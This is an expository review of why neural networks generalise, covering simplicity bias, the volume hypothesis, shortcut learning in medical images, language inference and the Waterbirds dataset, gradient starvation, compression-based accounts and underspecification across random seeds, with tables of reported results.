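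These priors come from random weights, and training could override them. To test this, Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with an estimate of the likelihood to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The prediction matched the main trends among networks trained by gradient descent from a thousand different starts. Larger starting weights also led to more complex random functions and more test errors on photographs and handwritten digits. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so these results show only that the same pattern appears.

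Networks also tend to learn simple functions first. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught 87 people and a small network to sort eight bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", sorted most of the bees correctly. People and networks both learned the bees that fitted the simple rule before the exceptions. As they learned, the *sensitivity* of their answers rose, meaning that changing a single feature changed the answer more often. Later the experimenters hid one feature of each bee. Among the 20 people who had mastered a task with three possible simple rules, those who had relied on a particular feature while learning tended to rely on it again.

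### Random sampling and gradient descent

If the prior explains so much, gradient descent may hardly matter. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed what became the *volume hypothesis*: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up most of the space, so a procedure that finds a fit will probably find a good one. An early measurement in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) was consistent with this. In a small network that had to classify points on a spiral, typical weights with no training errors had very high test accuracy.

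Later tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit its labels, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes with techniques from molecular physics and found that, in many of their models, typical fitting weights did at least as well as carefully trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* they set out to test the range in between.

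The study used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so that measuring a volume meant counting settings of the weights. Even the smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings, too many to check one by one. The counts were instead estimated with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings share each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm usually rejects moves towards combinations with high estimates. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of settings for each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

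The figures below are test accuracies, in per cent, for the smallest network on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, each with ten categories. "Typical" means the most common test accuracy among weights that fit every training label.

| Training images | Digits, typical weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
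| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Guessing would score 10%, so even with 30 images the prior beats chance without gradient descent. Gradient descent roughly doubles the prior's score at that size, but its lead shrinks as the data grow. Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier findings, because the way gradient descent searches matters most when examples are scarce and the network's design accounts for more of the result as their number grows.

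That seems right as a trend, but the lead never disappeared. With 600 images it still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points across three network designs and both datasets. For the deeper network on digits it grew, from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Nobody has run the same count with tens of thousands of images or with ordinary continuous weights, so it is too early to call gradient descent a minor detail.

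Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation. Whether a fitting set of weights does well on new data depends on the intended concept, which the training set does not determine. They think that when the intended concept is simple, good solutions occupy a large volume because of simplicity bias.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Many researchers now say that neural networks succeed because training follows this maxim. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn object that this account relies for its credibility on older theorems about a different kind of simplicity. Those theorems, from learning theory, concern the simplicity of a *class* of concepts, meaning roughly how few labellings it can fit, whereas the newer accounts concern the simplicity of an *individual* concept,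 such as its smoothness or the length of its description. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual concept to good generalisation.

A class can be small even when the concepts in it are complicated. Ten very complicated concepts make up a small class, and the classical guarantee covers them exactly as it would cover ten simple ones. Conversely, the curves sin(*αx*) have only one adjustable number, *α*, but the class has an infinite VC dimension. The simplicity of an individual concept also depends on the language used to describe it, as the example of grue showed. Aaronson replied that changing the language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for a given sequence the difference can be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are compared. Calling a network's preference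 "simplicity" therefore does not show that the preference is a good one.

 The best reply is that a guarantee can rest on the prior itself, whatever one calls the preference it expresses. The proof of the sample-size formula for finite classes divides the risk *δ* of an unlucky sample equally among the concepts, but nothing requires equal shares. Give each concept *f* the share *δ* × *P*(*f*) instead, where *P* is any prior that someone fixed before seeing the data. The same steps then prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every concept *f* that fits all *m* random examples satisfies

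error of *f* ≤ (ln(1/*P*(*f*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*.

If a concept with a prior of one in a million fits 500 examples, its error is at most 3.4% at 95% confidence. If its prior is 2^(−1000), the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. Pakman and colleagues describe similar reasoning for a learner that tries random weights until one setting fits. If random weights produce the intended concept with probability *p*, the learner tries at most about 1/*p* concepts, so it behaves as though its hypothesis class had only about 1/*p* members.

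Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss bounds of this family and argue that their usefulness depends entirely on the prior. The guarantee holds for any prior, including one that favours grue-like concepts, but it is useful only if some concept with a high prior fits the data. With random labels, none does. They are right that the mathematics cannot establish that this condition is met, but we can measure whether it is. A network's design and starting weights fix its prior in advance, so nobody can later choose a language that makes the learned concept look simple. Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels compress well, and Mingard and colleagues showed that weakening the bias towards simplicity makes performance on simple concepts worse. These results make simplicity bias a good part of the explanation, though not one that follows from a general law of reasoning.

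This leaves the question of why real labels suit the prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Other explanations cover a single domain. For instance, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that natural images have a statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to exploit. The narrower explanations look more promising, because the same bias that helps with some tasks hurts performance on others.

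### When the bias hurts

*Parity* is a standard test case. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. It takes one sentence to describe, yet changing any bit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is as high as possible. Its description is also long in some languages. For example, the parity of seven bits needs 64 conjunctions when written as a list of conjunctions joined by "or". Mingard's thesis studies a simplified network for which the length of such a list is the natural measure of complexity, and the functions this network cannot learn are those that need long lists.

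Different network designs prefer different concepts. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits in a string, while transformers had trouble even fitting the training data. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, the transformers generalised well and the LSTMs overfitted badly. The transformers also learned such sparse functions perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training data was noisy. A strong preference for insensitive functions, whose output rarely changes when one bit is flipped, helps a learner ignore irrelevant bits and errors but makes it harder to learn functions like parity that depend on every bit.

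*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on tasks where the concept was the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. With 16 bits, both designs learned the intended concept from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, although a huge number of other concepts also fitted those examples. As the tasks grew larger, the transformers began having difficulty before the fully connected networks did, but wrong labels affected them less. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

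Some of the transformers' failures on parity were due to too little training. With 18 bits and 10,000 training steps, a transformer given 2,400 examples fitted 99.3% of them but scored 53.7% on new inputs, barely above chance. One given 80,000 examples scored only 50.6% even on its training set. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the network with 80,000 examples reached 100% on both its training set and new inputs. A poor score on parity can therefore mean that training stopped too early rather than that the network settled on a simpler concept.

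Noise in the inputs can make the wrong concept the better predictor. Suppose the intended concept is "all three bits are 1", and noise flips each bit with probability 0.25 after someone has labelled the clean string. When the learner sees three ones, the chance that the clean string also had three ones is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is "no" even for this input. A learner that minimises its errors on these data should therefore always answer "no", and it will be wrong about three ones when the noise is gone.

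*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise of this kind usually makes the best predictor less sensitive than the intended concept. Parity is an exception because it remains the best predictor from noisy bits, and transformers learned sparse parities despite the noise. The transformers generally failed on 3,200 randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was nearly the best possible. Any learner that minimised its errors would have made the same choice, so this failure alone does not show that simplicity bias does harm.

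To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the intended concept and a much less sensitive one predicted the noisy labels almost equally well. Transformers learned the less sensitive concept. When the researchers added a term to the loss that penalized low sensitivity, transformers could learn the intended concept, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the bias caused the failure in that case. The penalty did not work where noise made the less sensitive concept much more accurate than the intended one. The experiments also used more noise than many natural datasets are likely to contain.

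The right amount of bias also varies among image tasks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. They measured this bias by comparing how strongly a model's outputs responded to coarse and to fine detail. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias towards coarse detail tended to do better on pictures from a new source. Models with a weaker bias tended to be more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to a picture to cause an error.

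Paren also trained both designs on inputs with five easy features that matched the label only 60% of the time and one parity feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both designs fitted about 99.9% of the training labels, but they mostly failed to use the parity feature once it spanned ten or more bits.

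## Why do networks learn shortcuts?

Networks trained on ordinary photographs can fail to use a reliable feature, just as Paren's networks failed to use parity. A network whose training photographs show cows mainly in fields may rely on the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues, who use this example, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. *Shortcut learning* is the process by which a network learns such a rule.

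Shortcut learning requires both data that contain a shortcut and a learner that uses it. Photographs of cows often show grass because cows eat it, so a million more photographs of the same kind would have the same correlation. A network can learn to use the grass to identify cows because any feature that separates the categories lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with being a cow.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually telling the walls apart by the smell of the paint.

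### Shortcuts in X-rays and sentences

In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained the networks on several combinations of these sources and tested them both at hospitals in the training data and at new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, performance was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on its scans, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others.

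Suppose 40 of 100 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 2 of 100 from hospital B. A network that flags every X-ray from A and none from B catches 40 of the 42 cases and correctly clears 98 of the 158 healthy patients, without using any information about the lungs. Within hospital A, it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones because it flags everyone.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent COVID-19 detectors also relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. They blamed the way developers had gathered the training data, which they called a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They also warned that a good score on outside data does not prove that a system uses the right evidence, because that data may contain the same shortcut.

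More recent work suggests that networks still learn shortcuts, and that these can be hard to detect. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers hid different parts of medical images from convolutional networks. On chest X-rays, the networks' scores gave strong evidence that they used regions with no medical relevance. On photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, the scores gave no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers warn that there could still be one, because a network can use the wrong feature within the right region. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on editing chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts, lists several known sources: the marker that indicates the patient's left side, signs of age or sex, and devices such as pacemakers.

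The clearest early case in language comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second, but it would then wrongly answer yes if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 labelled pairs.

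They then wrote HANS, a test set in which the rule is right half the time. It also covers two narrower versions of the rule. BERT, an early transformer language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test after fine-tuning. Its scores on HANS, where guessing would score 50%, are below.

| Rule for answering "yes" | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
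|---|---|---|
| The first sentence contains every word of the second | 95% | 16% |
| The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | 99% | 4% |
| The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first | 98% | 16% |

A score of 4% is more informative than a score of 50%, which is about what random guessing would produce. To be wrong nearly every time, the network must be applying some definite rule.

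BERT probably had the grammar it needed for HANS. It had done well on earlier tests that require telling a sentence's subject from its object, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to the training set. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS and did no worse on MNLI. It did not always improve on kinds of sentence they had left out. In one run, the added examples included passive sentences for which the answer was no, but none for which it was yes. BERT then got every passive "yes" wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, answering no whenever a sentence was passive.

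### Waterbirds

Hospitals and sentences differ in many ways at once, so researchers also build datasets in which they control the shortcut. The most widely used is probably Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

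In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so accuracy can be measured separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The lowest of the four scores is the *worst-group accuracy*. The average score weights each group by its share of the training set.

A rule that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Sagawa and colleagues got close to these figures with a standard image network that they stopped early in training, which averaged 93.8% and scored 6.7% on the worst group. When they let training run until the network fitted every label, its average accuracy reached 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy reached 60.0%.

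The background rule alone does not fit the training labels, because it misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. So the fully trained network had to learn something else as well. It correctly classified every training picture in its worst group but only 60% of new pictures of that kind, which suggests that it had partly memorised the exceptions. A few counterexamples in the training set can therefore stop a network from relying only on a shortcut, but the network may still mostly depend on it.

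*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) used a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, and another that changed the mix of species within a rare group. Most earlier methods for reducing shortcuts had notably lower worst-group accuracy when the species mix changed.

### Predictivity and availability

In Waterbirds, the bird always indicated the right label and the background did so only 95% of the time, so reliability alone cannot explain why a network would use the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

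To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature *z*_c and a shortcut feature *z*_s. Each number tends to be positive in one category and negative in the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network never receives these numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

*x* = *α*_s *z*_s *w*_s + *α*_c *z*_c *w*_c,

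where *w*_s and *w*_c are fixed random directions and the multipliers *α* set how large each feature looms in the input. Raising *α*_s makes the shortcut more available and leaves its predictivity unchanged.

The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so equally often or less often. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

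The same thing happened with pictures. Each contained a circle and a square, with one feature carried by each shape's colour and made more or less available by the shape's size. An 18-layer image network favoured the larger shape even when that shape was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, make such effective shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues tested this on pictures from Waterbirds and found that enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong answer.

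Hermann and colleagues proved that a two-layer *linear* network, in which each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, has no bias towards the more available feature, while an approximation to a *ReLU* network, in which each unit replaces negative sums with zero, does. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the feature's availability and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time *μ* is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time it is 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than about 24% more available than the other. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it assumes that examples within a category lie close together.

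That assumption matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that even a linear network can favour a shortcut. Both analyses use the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, the kernel breaks training down into patterns of answers, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue *λ*, and under a squared-error loss, the network's remaining error along that pattern after training time *t* is proportional to exp(−*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

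Lim and colleagues considered data that fall into clusters of unequal size, as in Waterbirds, where the pictures with a matching background far outnumber the rest. The direction of a large cluster has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it quickly. It also keeps more influence once training is over. If the cluster centres all lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another, then the final weight on cluster *k* has the size

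*π*_k / (*v* + *π*_k),

where *π*_k is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each. If *v* is 1, a large cluster gets a weight of 0.31 and a small one 0.05, a ratio of about 6.5. If *v* is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and the difference almost disappears. The linear networks that Hermann and colleagues analysed were unbiased in a setting with little variance and balanced categories, so the two results are compatible.

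Lim and colleagues also measured availability on real photographs, by how closely a set of labels lines up with the top patterns of a trained network's kernel. Shortcut labels were more available than the true ones on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. But they found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so this is more an explanation after the fact than a forecast of which shortcut a network will learn.

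### Gradient starvation

After a network learns the available feature, it often doesn't learn the better one. One reason is that learning the first feature removes most of the gradient that would lead the network to learn anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*.

Suppose a network classifies digits by their colour and shape. Its output is a score *f*, the label *y* is +1 or −1, and the loss on one example is the usual *cross-entropy*, log(1 + exp(−*yf*)). The gradient then pushes the score towards the correct label with a force of

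1 / (1 + exp(*yf*)).

At the start of training *f* is 0, so every example exerts a force of 0.5 and both features begin to grow. Colour grows faster because it is easier to extract. Once colour alone has brought *yf* up to 4, the force has fallen to 0.018. Shape depends on the same force to grow, and that force is now about a twenty-eighth of its initial value. The loss is close to zero and training has almost stopped, although the network has barely begun to use shape.

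Exceptions weaken this effect but do not remove it. If colour is wrong on 5 of 100 examples, its contribution stops growing when the pushes for and against it balance, at a score of ln(95/5), or about 2.9. By then the total push towards shape has fallen from 50 to 9.5, and the five exceptions supply half of it. If the network memorises those five, that half disappears too. This would explain why the Waterbirds network fitted its exceptions without learning to handle new ones.

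Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the idea precisely. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if strengthening *i* lowers the network's final response to *j*. They proved that in a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled, the stronger feature starves the weaker. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two categories of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the categories, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

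The best-known test by Pezeshki and colleagues used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one category and 5 to 9 in the other. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a penalty on large scores, which keeps the force from dying away, raised the test score to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned colour, since it scored only 9.4% on pictures with the digit removed, but it had learned shape as well.

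This is good evidence that starvation had kept the network from using shape. But colour was the more predictive feature in training, so a learner that minimised its training errors should have relied on colour even without starvation. The researchers also acknowledge that they tuned the penalty on the test environment. Lim and colleagues add that as the penalty gets stronger, a linear network approaches the solution it would have reached with a squared-error loss. That solution still favours the shortcut when clusters are unequal, so the cross-entropy loss cannot be the only cause.

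Randomness in training also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour almost at once and shape only later. It relied more on colour when the images were noisy and less when the training batches were smaller. Their theory predicts the benefit of small batches, but it assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, which may not always hold.

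### The cost of describing a concept

Availability and starvation explain why a network starts with a shortcut and may stay with it, but not how much data would make the network abandon it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives an answer from data compression.

Imagine sending *N* labels to someone who already has the inputs. You first send a model *p* that predicts labels, which takes *L*(*p*) bits. You then send each label in a code based on the model's predictions, at a cost of −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) bits. A label that the model considered certain costs nothing, one that it gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one that it gave 1/8 costs three. On average, the whole message takes

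*L*(*p*) + *N* × (*H* + *D*(*p*))

bits. Here *H* is the randomness in the labels that no model could predict, and *D*(*p*) is the excess cost per label of using *p* instead of the true probabilities. Since *H* is the same for every model, the shortest message comes from the model that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*),

or model cost + *N* × excess cost per label. Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave roughly as if they minimised this sum.

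Three concepts with invented costs show what follows. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess cost of 0.20 bits per label. A robust concept, which uses only features that stay reliable everywhere, takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05. An environment-reading concept works out where each input came from, say which hospital, and exploits the regularities of that place. It takes 5,100 bits and has an excess of 0.01. The totals, leaving out *H*, are:

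| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust concept | Environment-reading concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,150 | 5,110 |
| 20,000 | 4,100 | **2,100** | 5,300 |
| 200,000 | 40,100 | 11,100 | **7,100** |

The robust concept needs 1,000 more bits than the shortcut but saves 0.15 bits on each label, so it overtakes the shortcut at 1,000/0.15, or about 6,667 examples. The environment-reading concept overtakes the robust one at 4,000/0.04 = 100,000 examples. The learner therefore settles on the shortcut below about 6,667 examples, the robust concept between there and 100,000, and the environment-reading concept above 100,000. The environment-reading concept predicts the training source better than the robust one but may fail at a new hospital.

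The range of dataset sizes that favours the robust concept can also disappear. If the shortcut's excess loss were 0.055 instead of 0.20, the robust concept would not overtake it until 200,000 examples, and by then the environment-reading concept would already be ahead of both. A shortcut that is never wrong in training has no excess loss, so more data of the same kind can never favour a more complex concept over it. Position was a shortcut of this kind in the star-and-moon pictures.

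By the same formula, correcting the errors of a background rule that is right 95% of the time on Waterbirds takes about 0.29 bits per label, or roughly 1,370 bits over 4,795 pictures. An ideal compressor would therefore keep the background rule if describing a perfect bird concept took more than about 1,370 bits beyond those needed to describe the rule. That seems like very few extra bits for a learner that starts with no knowledge of birds.

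To test the theory, Marty and colleagues estimated *L*(*p*) by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. At each size they recorded how much worse the network predicted new labels than the final network did, and added up these differences. A concept is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples, so the measure is close to availability. Because it is based on the network's own learning curves, it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The theory takes that difference as given and predicts when the network will switch.

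The task was again to separate digits below 5 from the rest, with colours that depended on both the label and the environment. In one version, colour gave the right label for about 75% of pictures and shape gave it for all of them. As the training set grew, small networks shifted from using colour to using shape, as predicted.

In another version, the two environments were equally common and used opposite colour codes, so colour alone didn't predict the label, and 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. Each picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, and each environment had its own 50 random watermark patterns. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label without error. As the training set grew, networks relied more on shape up to a medium size, then shifted to the watermark and colour, which made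 them less robust.

Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. They compared the size at which the theory predicted a switch with the size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. The two sizes were close, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only concepts that use one set of features or another, never a mixture. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because measuring a model's complexity requires training from scratch many times. Real photographs contain many overlapping features that only partly predict the label, and nobody has yet shown that the switching points can be predicted for these.

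## How can one tell which concept a model has learned?

Held-out accuracy cannot show which concept a model has learned, because the test set contains few inputs, and often none, on which the candidate concepts disagree. The accuracies of two concepts can differ by at most the share of test inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on one test input in a thousand, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if they disagree on every input from some other source.

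Finding out which concept a model has learned therefore requires testing it on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues could easily make these for stars and moons because they had designed the shortcut themselves. This is harder with photographs and sentences, because nobody has a list of all the concepts that fit the examples.

### Training the same network again

One method is to train the same network several times and change only the *random seed*, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trained networks do equally well on held-out data but differ on a new kind of input, they have learned different concepts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine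 Learning*, 2020).

A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Its two unknowns are *β*, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early case numbers can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.3 per day if *β* is 0.8 and *D* is 2, and also if *β* is 0.35 and *D* is 20. But the first epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%.

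For their main test on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then ran *stress tests* on the copies, using inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that does not appear on a held-out test. Some used distorted versions of the ordinary test pictures. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

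| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The low averages show that the network performs badly on these pictures, but the evidence of underspecification is in the last column. The copies' scores differed far more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, whereas a flaw common to all the copies would have lowered their scores by about the same amount. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also did not predict its score on distorted ones. A much larger network scored 86.2% on ordinary pictures, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

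Models with similar scores can also give different answers to the same examples. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same categories. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because networks that are often wrong can give many different wrong answers.

Language models varied too. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair task with the word-overlap shortcut. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out pairs of the same kinds of text. These scores barely predicted how well a model did on HANS, where the shortcut often fails (the rank correlation was 0.07). In another task, the models rated how similar two sentences were, and the researchers checked whether the models associated occupations with men or women.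 The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending only on the seeds.

In a recent speech recognition replication, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found an even larger contrast. They fine-tuned a speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. The seed still had an effect with 960 hours of more varied recordings, but a smaller one.

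In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models of five sizes, the largest with 410 million weights, and found that training generally went very similarly across seeds. This is compatible with the other results, because models can learn at the same pace and still differ on unusual inputs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

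Retrained copies of a model can agree with one another and still have learned the wrong concept. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks reflect the surgeon's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the picture, so the most accurate predictor on held-out pictures has to use them. Every copy would probably learn to use the marks, so retraining would reveal no difference between copies.

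### Setting cues in conflict

To tell which of two concepts a model has learned, researchers can make inputs that the two concepts would label differently. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this for shape and texture. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but have little or no texture. Networks did much worse than people on these images, but they had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

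They therefore made pictures that contained both cues but assigned them to different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, in 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified these originals correctly. A program then repainted the objects with the textures to give 1,280 pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score was

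shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which leaves out every answer that matched neither cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture.

They also showed that the network's design did not force the preference for texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias was 81%. A network evidently does not need to learn overall shape to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. One limited to patches nine pixels wide included the right category in its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

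The test has several weaknesses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture substantially raised shape bias across 86 networks, although the networks had not changed. Burgert and colleagues add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

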